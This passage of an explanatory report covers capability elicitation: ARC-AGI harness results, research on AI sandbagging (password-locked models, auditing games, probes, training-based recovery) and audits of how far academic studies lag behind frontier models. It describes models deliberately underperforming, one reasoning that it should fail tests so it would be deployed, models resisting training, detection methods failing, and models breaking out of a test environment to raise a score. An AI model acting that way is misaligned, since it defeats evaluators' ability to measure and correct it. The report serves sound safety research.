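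ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this system scored 43%. With ARC Prize's plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles and 5% on a hidden set. OpenAI's newer o1-preview scored 21% and 18% without a program search, well below the older GPT-4o with one. ARC Prize also reports that Jeremy Berman's system, which wrote new programs based on the most successful earlier ones, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 14% to 53.6% with up to 500 programs per puzzle.

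ARC Prize says that brute-force search without AI can solve at least half of the puzzles, but that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. That is about 50,000 times as many as Greenblatt used. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4o, rather than the search, was mainly responsible for finding plausible rules.

The benchmark is now nearly solved. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI claims 98.5% for its current flagship model in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

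### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the current version, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as the squared ratio of the human baseline for actions to the model's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.5%.

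On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on its hidden "semi-private" games. The model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in what the model can see from earlier turns. The Standard harness sends back earlier screens and the model's visible replies, but discards its private reasoning after every turn. Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest turns. The model can write notes in its replies, but it has to select what to record. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning between turns and uses compaction instead of dropping old turns.

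ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs at each reasoning setting (costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
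| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every setting, so extra spending doesn't explain the gap. On games solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

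In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as with reasoning set to low. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off has to write its working in its visible reply, which that harness keeps.

ARC Prize uses the two scores to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on, and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

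OpenAI reports only the 99.9% and says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. In a footnote, it explains that the harness changes two settings to match real-world use better, and that neither targets ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had argued for these settings, retained reasoning and compaction, that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argued that it trains and sells its models with these settings on, so a test without them forces the model to work out the game again on every turn.

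OpenAI has a good argument about the settings, but its launch table is misleading. The table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. Sol's score comes from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far ahead of Sol, so part of the gain shown in the table came from the harness.

### Which memory feature mattered

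OpenAI changed both settings together, so its result doesn't show how much each one mattered. Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate their effects in *When the harness decides success*, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. The model averaged 9 points in a close copy of the Standard harness. The average rose to 63 when summaries replaced the deleted turns, but fell to 36 when Lencevicius also removed the sentence inviting the model to keep notes. In the full Provider Adapter, which has no such sentence but retains the reasoning, the model averaged 72.

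This suggests that losing old turns caused much of the drop in scores, and that summaries and notes can largely make up for the missing private reasoning. But Lencevicius counted only one run per game in each setup, and chose games with a large known gap. On one game, two runs in the Standard setup scored 58 and 18.

A larger experiment by Lencevicius gives firmer evidence of when lost memory matters. A low-cost OpenAI model was shown a fact early in a task and needed it later to choose among ten options. The model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it had the full record, and in all 200 when the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in 15, slightly fewer than guessing would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern.

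ARC-AGI-3 is probably unusually sensitive to this part of the harness, because a player that works out a game's hidden rule and then forgets it can't look it up, while an agent repairing software can usually reopen a file it has forgotten. A 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't imply a similar gap on coding tests.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

Critics of harness results say that a good enough harness does the model's work for it. That hardly matters to someone who only wants the job done, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will do on other tasks. If the harness revealed an ability the model already had, the model's scores on other tests may also be too low, but if the harness added the ability, the gain is probably limited to the tasks it was designed for.

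Three tests help distinguish ability a model already had from ability the method added: whether a few examples are enough, whether the method avoids supplying task-specific knowledge, and whether the gain carries over to new tasks.

A handful of examples can show a model what is required but can't teach it much mathematics, so the number of examples matters. The scientific fine-tuning in the table above used 118 gigabytes of text and about a tenth as much compute as the original training, which is enough to teach a lot. But the number of examples can mislead. Davidson and colleagues describe coding models that improved by training on up to a million puzzles and solutions written by models, after a computer had checked that the solutions worked. If a model wrote the examples itself, the only new information was which of its own programs were correct, so the training seems to have revealed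 an ability more than added one.

Task knowledge is easier to spot. When a small model trains on GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4 supplies knowledge that the small model may have lacked. With Toolformer, the calculator does the arithmetic, and the model only decides to use it. Tools don't always replace the model's skill. In a separate test on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could run code, and it wrote a maze solver and a program to predict guards' patrols. ARC Prize correctly says that such results measure the model and its tools together, but Astra wrote these programs itself.

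*ARC-AGI-3* gives a clear example of a gain that did not carry over from one game to another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one, while in another game it scored 0% both ways. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and carry out a suitable strategy, but that it needed the harness to find one, at least for that kind of game.

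In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models wrote a harness, tried it on five ARC-AGI-3 games and revised it twice. Their scores improved more on those five games than on games withheld from them. Repeated revision also uses extra compute, which can raise scores even if the harness is no better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore includes runs in which the model keeps refining its answers while the harness stays fixed.

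Astra's 99.9% score passes all three tests. The adapter supplied no examples or advice about the games, the settings are general, and the games were hidden. The same kind of change also helped other models. In published runs on the 25 public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash won nine with the adapter and none without it. The 62.7% score reflects a real weakness, since Astra could have written better notes and didn't. But 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do on these games, and it cost less to obtain.

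Greenblatt's result reflects both GPT-4o's own ability and help from outside the model. Nobody gave GPT-4o the rule behind any puzzle, and the method worked on puzzles it had not seen. But a person chose the strategy of writing and testing programs, and the harness ran the tests. The experiment therefore showed that GPT-4o could sometimes write the right program, while the harness added a reliable way to recognise it. The same approach should work elsewhere only if the task includes a way to check answers.

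Two more claims are hard to judge. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents, which offers an open-source harness, reports 99.95% with the same model. Both are promoting their own software. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the hidden ones. If the companies tested on the public games, some of the gain came from the games being easier, and their engineers could have adjusted the harness to suit those games.

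### How much is still untapped

Some people think current models can do much more than anyone has yet gotten them to do, because companies put more effort into training the next model than into studying the last one, and users kept discovering new things GPT-3 could do long after its release. They expect today's models to look much stronger in three years, once people have learned how to use them. Developers are still improving their harnesses. For example, OpenAI says that summaries can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed, so it is giving Astra persistent notes and a searchable record in Codex, its coding product.

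The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the capability that is easy to elicit. Training rewards a model for success on scored tasks, so the model learns to use techniques that users once had to supply. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain of thought, which began as an outside technique used with GPT-3 and was later built into o1 by OpenAI. Results on ARC-AGI-1 also fit this view, since new models solve nearly all of its puzzles without Greenblatt's 2,048 programs.

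People who hold this view usually make an exception for tasks that are hard to score, such as running a shop for several months. Developers can't easily reward success they can't measure, so models may have abilities on these tasks that training hasn't brought out. One can estimate an upper limit by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on these tasks as on scored tasks of similar difficulty. This limit is rough because the scores on the measurable tasks could themselves be too low.

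The Astra result fits the second view better, even though it looks like strong evidence for a large reserve. OpenAI already trained its models to work with retained reasoning and sold them that way. The extra 37 points were missing from the Standard leaderboard, but OpenAI and anyone who used its recommended settings could get them.

Better evidence of unused capability would be outsiders beating a developer's own best setup on tasks they hadn't seen. Little such evidence exists so far. In the self-built harness study, choosing each model's best version by its score on the development games raised scores on the held-back games by only 4.5 points (uncertainty range 0.8 to 8.7). The models themselves had done two rounds of revision, so a skilled team working for months might do much better.

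When a test uses the developer's recommended settings, the amount of hidden capability that remains is probably modest for tasks that a computer can score. It could be much larger for long, messy work, where neither developers nor outsiders have good measurements.

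## Models that underperform on purpose

More tokens, better prompts and better tools raise a score only if the model is trying to do the task. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, a term from competitive sport for playing below one's real ability to gain an advantage later. "Deliberate" need not imply anything like a human motive, only that the model has the ability and its behaviour in the test conceals it.

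### Sandbagging and other causes of a low score

A model that fails to report a security flaw in a program is sandbagging only if it found the flaw and reported that the program is safe. It may instead have been unable to find the flaw, or have run out of tokens before it reached the right file. It may also have refused to help with hacking, which an evaluator can see in the transcript.

Ordinary elicitation handles the other causes fairly well. A larger budget helps a model that ran out of tokens, and a developer can supply evaluators with a version trained not to refuse. But repeated attempts don't help if the model withholds the right answer every time. Its probability of success on each attempt, p, is then zero, so the probability of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is also zero. The capability curve would be flat, and an evaluator would probably mistake it for an ordinary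 plateau.

Multiple-choice tests sometimes reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options will get about 25 right, and has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A model that scores 10 probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) traces this idea to clinical neuropsychology, where examiners use below-chance scores to identify people who do the same. A score at or above chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, since a capable model could make mistakes at a believable rate.

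Models might hold back on safety work as well as on tests of dangerous skills. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between hiding a dangerous ability in order to avoid restrictions and making a half-hearted effort at safety work, such as reviewing code for flaws. Safety work is harder to check because it often has no answer key and has to be judged by a human reviewer or a weaker model.

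A developer could also deliberately hide what a model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. The concealment could even be accidental, if a developer tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but only hides it.

### Password-locked models

To test a method for recovering hidden ability, researchers need to know how much ability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Researchers then try to raise the score without using the password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, express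 the result of such an attempt as

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked and 90% with the password, and elicitation brings it to 76%, the recovery is 56/70, or 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fairly small models on coding problems, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of bugs in code. When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

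The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models given answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

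Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas, and training on one subject often unlocked subjects with a different password. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate the task but someone can check the answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and bug explanation, as long as the locked model was sometimes right. The results were worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

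*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used the same approach with a tougher lock, circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. They compared few-shot prompting, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues. Steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, largely failed against this lock.

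### Whether artificial locks resemble real concealment

All these experiments use models that researchers built to underperform. The main doubt is whether a model that sandbags for some other reason would be as easy to unlock.

Natural concealment may well be harder to remove by training than a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple if-then rule, while natural concealment might depend on the situation in more complicated ways. They had also just trained their models to do the hidden task well, so the ability may have been unusually easy to recover. To check whether adding the lock afterwards made it too easy to remove, they trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number.

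Researchers can't learn much from some models made to sandbag, because the sandbagging is too easy to remove. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, several countermeasures worked on models instructed to sandbag. But the countermeasures had damaged the models' ability to follow those instructions, so the result is weak evidence about models that sandbag without being told to. The researchers also had trouble training models to keep sandbagging under even weak countermeasures.

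Tan and colleagues found that how an ability was locked heavily affects whether it can be restored. They edited the model's internal activity at a single layer while it ran, moving it towards the value it has when the model answers properly. For locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, this restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. For circuit-broken models, it failed at every layer, but replaying the internal record of the password restored those models too. Both methods need information that an auditor may lack. The single-layer edit required 40 pairs of runs with the sandbagging switched on and off, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not have. The replay needs a password, although its exact wording mattered little.

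A real sandbagger might be easier to catch in one respect than a password-locked model, which doesn't have to work out when to underperform. If a real sandbagger did have to work this out, it might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find it.

### The auditing game

Recovering hidden ability is easier than detecting that a model was hiding it, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. In this study by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. A second team, who knew none of this, had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

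The investigators spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours when they could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Before training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
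| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second, fewer than coin flips would get on average. In the first stage, they wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.

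Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. After Baobab got 49.9% on a science test, an AI tool the investigators used flagged it for aiming at a score that was neither suspiciously high nor suspiciously low. The investigators also mistook inability for sandbagging in Yew, a small model presented as a larger one, because it made mistakes they didn't expect from a model of its apparent size.

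Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Many of these raised the harmless models' scores at least as much as Cedar's, and the investigators found no principled way to tell a suspicious gain from an ordinary one.

Probes, which here are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did better. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered the probes, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes in its review of later work that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

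Training on a single correct demonstration worked best. It brought Cedar above its password score on every test the investigators tried, which is how they caught Cedar. They ran out of time to train Oak this way on hacking tasks and wrongly cleared it. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

But training also raised the scores of some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and a small model that the investigators knew to be harmless gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models scored nearly 100% because the computer opponent always played the same way and the demonstration showed a winning sequence.

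Two other methods added little. Training the models not to refuse brought no improvement, although earlier studies had reported success with it. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models, which can disrupt sandbagging. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original when a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times when it wasn't, too small a difference to detect sandbagging reliably.

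These results come from one team of investigators and models designed to fool them. In an easier trial round, with less carefully prepared models, the investigators caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The game therefore shows that these methods can fail against such models, but it does not establish how often they would fail in a normal audit.

For a safety decision, it may not matter why a score was low. Training every model on the task before testing it removes both sandbagging and ordinary weak elicitation, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. Detecting sandbagging would still matter to anyone who wanted to know whether a developer or a model was being deceptive.

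### When fine-tuning gives a trustworthy upper estimate

If a model still does badly on a task after an evaluator fine-tunes it on that task, the new score can serve as an upper estimate of what the model could do only under certain conditions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out three. A model that sandbags on the test must also sandbag on the training tasks, training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must remove the behaviour.

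Training can fail to stop a model from sandbagging on tasks that weren't in the training set. Redwood Research imagines an evaluator with ten dangerous tasks, who trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the evaluator never trains on it. Similarly, Oak's hacking score didn't improve when investigators trained it on other kinds of task. Training directly on the tested task avoids this problem, but may teach the model a skill it didn't already have.

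Good demonstrations are another condition. A model that learns to imitate a less capable demonstrator may end up near the demonstrator's level, much as the locked models did with Llama 7B's answers. Even human experts may give poor demonstrations, because the best strategy for a model can be quite different from theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Evaluators do have the advantage of time, since a person can spend a week preparing a demonstration of something an agent does in five minutes.

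Weak demonstrations may be enough to restore most of a model's performance if reinforcement learning follows them. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested this on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive coding. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that combining the two methods recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was a small Llama model. The demonstrations broke the model's habit of giving wrong answers, so it began to try right ones, which reinforcement learning could reward. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, neither method was reliable alone.

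Training must also include enough examples. Redwood Research expects a few to suffice in most cases, because "do not sandbag" is simple to learn. Rare sandbagging is harder to remove. If a model holds back on one task in 200, which might be the dangerous one, its average training score falls by at most half a percentage point, so training only weakly discourages it.

Training must also converge on a good solution. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that can learn on the job for a month by updating a running memory. Current methods have trouble training a model over such long sequences. The model might have learned the skill by generalising from shorter tasks, even though its developer could not train it to show the skill in a test.

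Finally, the model must not resist training. If it never tries a good approach, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but fine-tuning on worked examples quickly recovered the ability. Worked examples show the model the right behaviour directly, so fine-tuning on them depends less on what the model tries.

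Fine-tuning on examples could still fail if the model can tell training from real use, because it might imitate the examples during training and underperform again afterwards. Ryd and colleagues found that their method depended on the model being unable to tell the difference. Redwood Research suggests mixing human and model text within each example so that the model can't easily recognise which parts it wrote. Redwood thinks a model could in principle interfere with training in more elaborate ways, but worries more about ordinary failures such as poor demonstrations.

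Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate may be well above what the model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points from one demonstration, but only 13 from its password. Overestimating is the safer mistake for someone deciding on safeguards, but the estimate would be far too high for someone asking how much better the model could do without further training.

### Sandbagging without instruction

Most demonstrations of sandbagging involve models that researchers told or trained to do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, describes two experiments. In one, researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might be dangerous. In the other, they gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and a reason to underperform, without telling it to do so. They informed it that it would not be deployed if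 it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

The UK AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sandbagging by using an automated monitor to search over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, it found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. Other researchers who looked for such reasoning about underperforming in models from 2025 also found none.

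If the monitor would have caught every case of sandbagging and the transcripts were typical, finding zero cases in 2,700 would put the sandbagging rate below about 1 in 900 test runs, with 95% confidence. But AISI acknowledges that models might sandbag in ways its monitor can't detect. The auditing game supports this concern, because Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Cedar's makers had trained it to underperform without visible reasoning, though, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that today's models could reliably avoid detection without special training.

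Evidence from 2026 is slightly more worrying. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about deliberately underperforming during training when they have enough information about their situation. They did so more often when they found this information in their environment than when it was in their instructions. The main limit on actual underperformance was the models' weak tendency to act on such plans, rather than an inability to form them.

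Evaluators can also look for indirect evidence of sandbagging. Redwood Research points out that a model that sandbags on a few tasks will have odd gaps in its abilities, while one that sandbags on many will face constant training from engineers trying to improve it. Such evidence helps only where evaluators can predict what a model should be able to do, and is weaker for unfamiliar skills.

In the best-documented recent case of misbehaviour in tests, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. They did so to get a higher score rather than to underperform, according to an analysis cited by Tan and colleagues.

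## How far academic studies lag behind the newest models

A doctor or teacher who looks up what AI can do in their field may well find a study of an older or weaker model than the ones people now use, even if nobody is hiding anything. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, is the broadest measurement of this problem.

### How the audit worked

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, for terms such as "large language model", "GPT" and "Claude". They found 112,303 candidate papers published from January 2022 to early April 2026. Of these, 18,574 reported a numerical result from testing at least one named model on a practical task. They compared five fields (medicine, coding, law, education and scientific reasoning) and put the remaining papers in a large "other" group.

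A language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract, because reading them all by hand would have cost far more than the project could afford. It recorded which models the paper tested and whether the conclusion was about those models or about AI in general. For the 4,766 papers with usable full text, it also looked for the test date and the settings.

Two people independently coded a sample of papers as a check. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.89 on each paper's field, 0.76 on whether the conclusion was about AI in general, and 0.68 on which model was the main one. The last score was below the 0.80 that the study plan required. The plan called for stopping at that point, but the work continued. Gringras and Salahshoor later applied a mechanical rule that takes the most capable model each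 paper tested as its main one, but they did not repeat the human check.

That rule tends to make the lag look smaller. When V4 Flash chose the main model itself, the median gap was about 2 points larger. The coders' disagreement therefore raises some doubt about how large the lag is, but not about whether it exists.

### Eight months behind on the day of the test

For each paper with enough information, the audit calculates

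gap = ECI of the best publicly available model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper.

The median gap is 10.45 points. About one paper in six tested the best available model and has a gap of zero. The median is lowest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09 points, and highest in education, at 12.63.

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. At that rate, 10.45 points is about eight months of progress. The tested model didn't necessarily come out eight months before the test, since a cheap model released last week could be 10 points behind the best.

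Publication adds to the delay. The median gap between the model a paper tests and the best model on the day of publication is 14.84 points, or about a year. The gap is larger for someone who finds the paper two years later.

The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, while the best models gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period. Researchers were therefore moving to better models, but only about two-thirds as fast as the best models improved. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. By 2024, GPT-4 had become the most common test model, and the best models were presumably not yet far ahead of it.

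### Old models, weaker siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the lag into three components. The simplest is testing an outdated model. In about 1,000 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or something older. The median gap for these papers was 29 points, or about two years of progress. Only 207 of them specified GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others listed only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor assumed meant GPT-3.5.

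Studies also lag when they test a weaker sibling of the best model, meaning one from the same family released within 90 days of it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and the less capable Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a study of Sonnet could be up to date and still miss what the family could do. The audit found 4,014 papers that tested a model when a stronger sibling was already available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points.

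That median depends heavily on the audit's methods and data. It has to be positive, because the audit counts only papers where a stronger sibling existed. Almost two-thirds of the papers also involve one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are exactly 90 days apart in the audit's data. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which would disqualify the pair and cut the median to 8.54. On a different capability index, from the company Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

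The last component is unreported settings. Only 21.2% of full texts on reasoning models say whether reasoning was on or off, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools say whether the model had access to them. A test date appears in 18.4% of full texts. Of the 3,052 papers that the audit could check fully, 36 reported every setting that applied. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI.

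Researchers who don't report their settings may still have used the strongest ones. But where they used weak settings, the 10.45 points don't include the resulting loss in performance, because Epoch AI calculates a model's ECI from its best result on each benchmark. A study that switched reasoning off therefore tested a weaker system than the model's ECI suggests.

Many abstracts also omit the model's name. An estimated 52.5% state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. V4 Flash flagged a little over 40%, but it missed about a quarter of the cases that the human coders found, so the estimate corrects for that. Using only one coder's labels for the correction gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder.

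### How firm the eight-month figure is

The size of the gap depends heavily on what the audit assumes where papers are silent.

| Assumption or sample | Median gap (ECI points) | Months of progress, at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis: tests took place 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 8.4 |
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 | 11.9 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 | 3.1 |
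| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 | 2.8 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 | 6.0 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model it offered at the time | 2.21 | 1.8 |

The 3.52-point figure comes from the 746 papers that give a usable test date and evaluate a model with an ECI score. Only this sample requires no guessing about dates, so the difference from 10.45 matters.

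Wrong dates could explain part of it. The 180 days are roughly the usual time from submission to publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit, so the tests in journal papers probably took place earlier than the audit assumes. That would make the real gap smaller. Preprints, which appear without peer review, may take less than 180 days, which would make their real gap larger. Dates alone could bring the whole sample down to about 3.5 points only if the typical test took place about a year before publication. That can't be true of every paper, because by the audit's own dates 5,359 papers tested a model that didn't exist a year before publication.

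The papers that state a test date probably also differ from those that don't. In medicine, 28% of full texts give one, against 5% in coding. The papers with full text come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and 2024 was the year with the smallest gap. Authors who record a test date may also choose their models more carefully. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers could separate the two explanations. If their median rose towards 10 points, the assumed dates would explain most of the difference, and if it stayed near 3.5, the difference would come from the papers themselves.

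The name "ChatGPT" causes a similar problem. For 1,897 papers in the main analysis, the audit had only that name to identify the model, so it assumed GPT-3.5. The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual OpenAI model, which showed that the assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. The bottom row of the table overcorrects and makes the gap too small. Of the 75 papers that ran tests after GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and named their OpenAI model, 46 had used an older one.

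In every version, the typical paper tested a model below the frontier, and the gap widens over time whatever dates are assumed. The size of the gap is much less certain, but three months to a year seems plausible.

### The calculation that leaves 12%

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several shortcomings in one study could add up. They use SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. They start from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored with its strongest reasoning setting, then apply nine downgrades, including older models and the loss of tools. If g₁ is the share of the score that remains after the first downgrade, g₂ the share after the second, and so on, then

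80.8% × g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉ = 9.9%.

The final score is about 12% of the original.

This multiplication assumes that each downgrade removes the same share of the score whatever else has changed, which is doubtful. Suppose removing an agent's tools halves its score, and removing its harness also halves it. Multiplying the two leaves 25% of the original score. But if both changes hurt for the same reason, that the model can no longer run its code, removing both might leave nearly 50%. Two downgrades together could also lower the score more than the multiplication predicts.

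Small errors also build up over nine steps. The average step keeps about 79% of the score. If it kept 85%, the model would retain 23%, almost twice as much. Only three of the nine steps use measured scores on this benchmark, and each of those involves a switch to an older model. The other six use estimates from the most similar published tests. Gringras and Salahshoor offer the calculation as an illustration, and it doesn't measure how much capability a typical study misses.

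### Three audits of medical research

Medicine has the most evidence on this question because other researchers have separately audited its literature. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) looked at how realistic the tests were. Of 4,609 studies, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models tested. Models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, but this figure pools studies published from 2022 to 2025, so it isn't an estimate for today's best models.

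Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked what 159 papers in leading journals reported about their test setup. According to the summary in *Frontier Lag*, 96.9% gave the model version, but only 50.9% gave the date of the test, 49.1% the exact prompt and 6.3% whether the model had web access. The share giving the date was still well above the 28% that Gringras and Salahshoor found across medicine.

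The closest comparison is *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), which measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026. It would have reached almost 33 months (11 quarters) if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. Their move to newer models therefore offset a little over half of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

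The eighteen-month lag is compatible with the eight months in *Frontier Lag* because the two audits measure lag differently. Bin Tareaf and colleagues include the time a paper spends in review. They also ignore how capable a model is, so a new small model counts as up to date. Both audits find that the lag is widening, so the trend is less likely to come from the assumptions in either one.

### Cost, access and time

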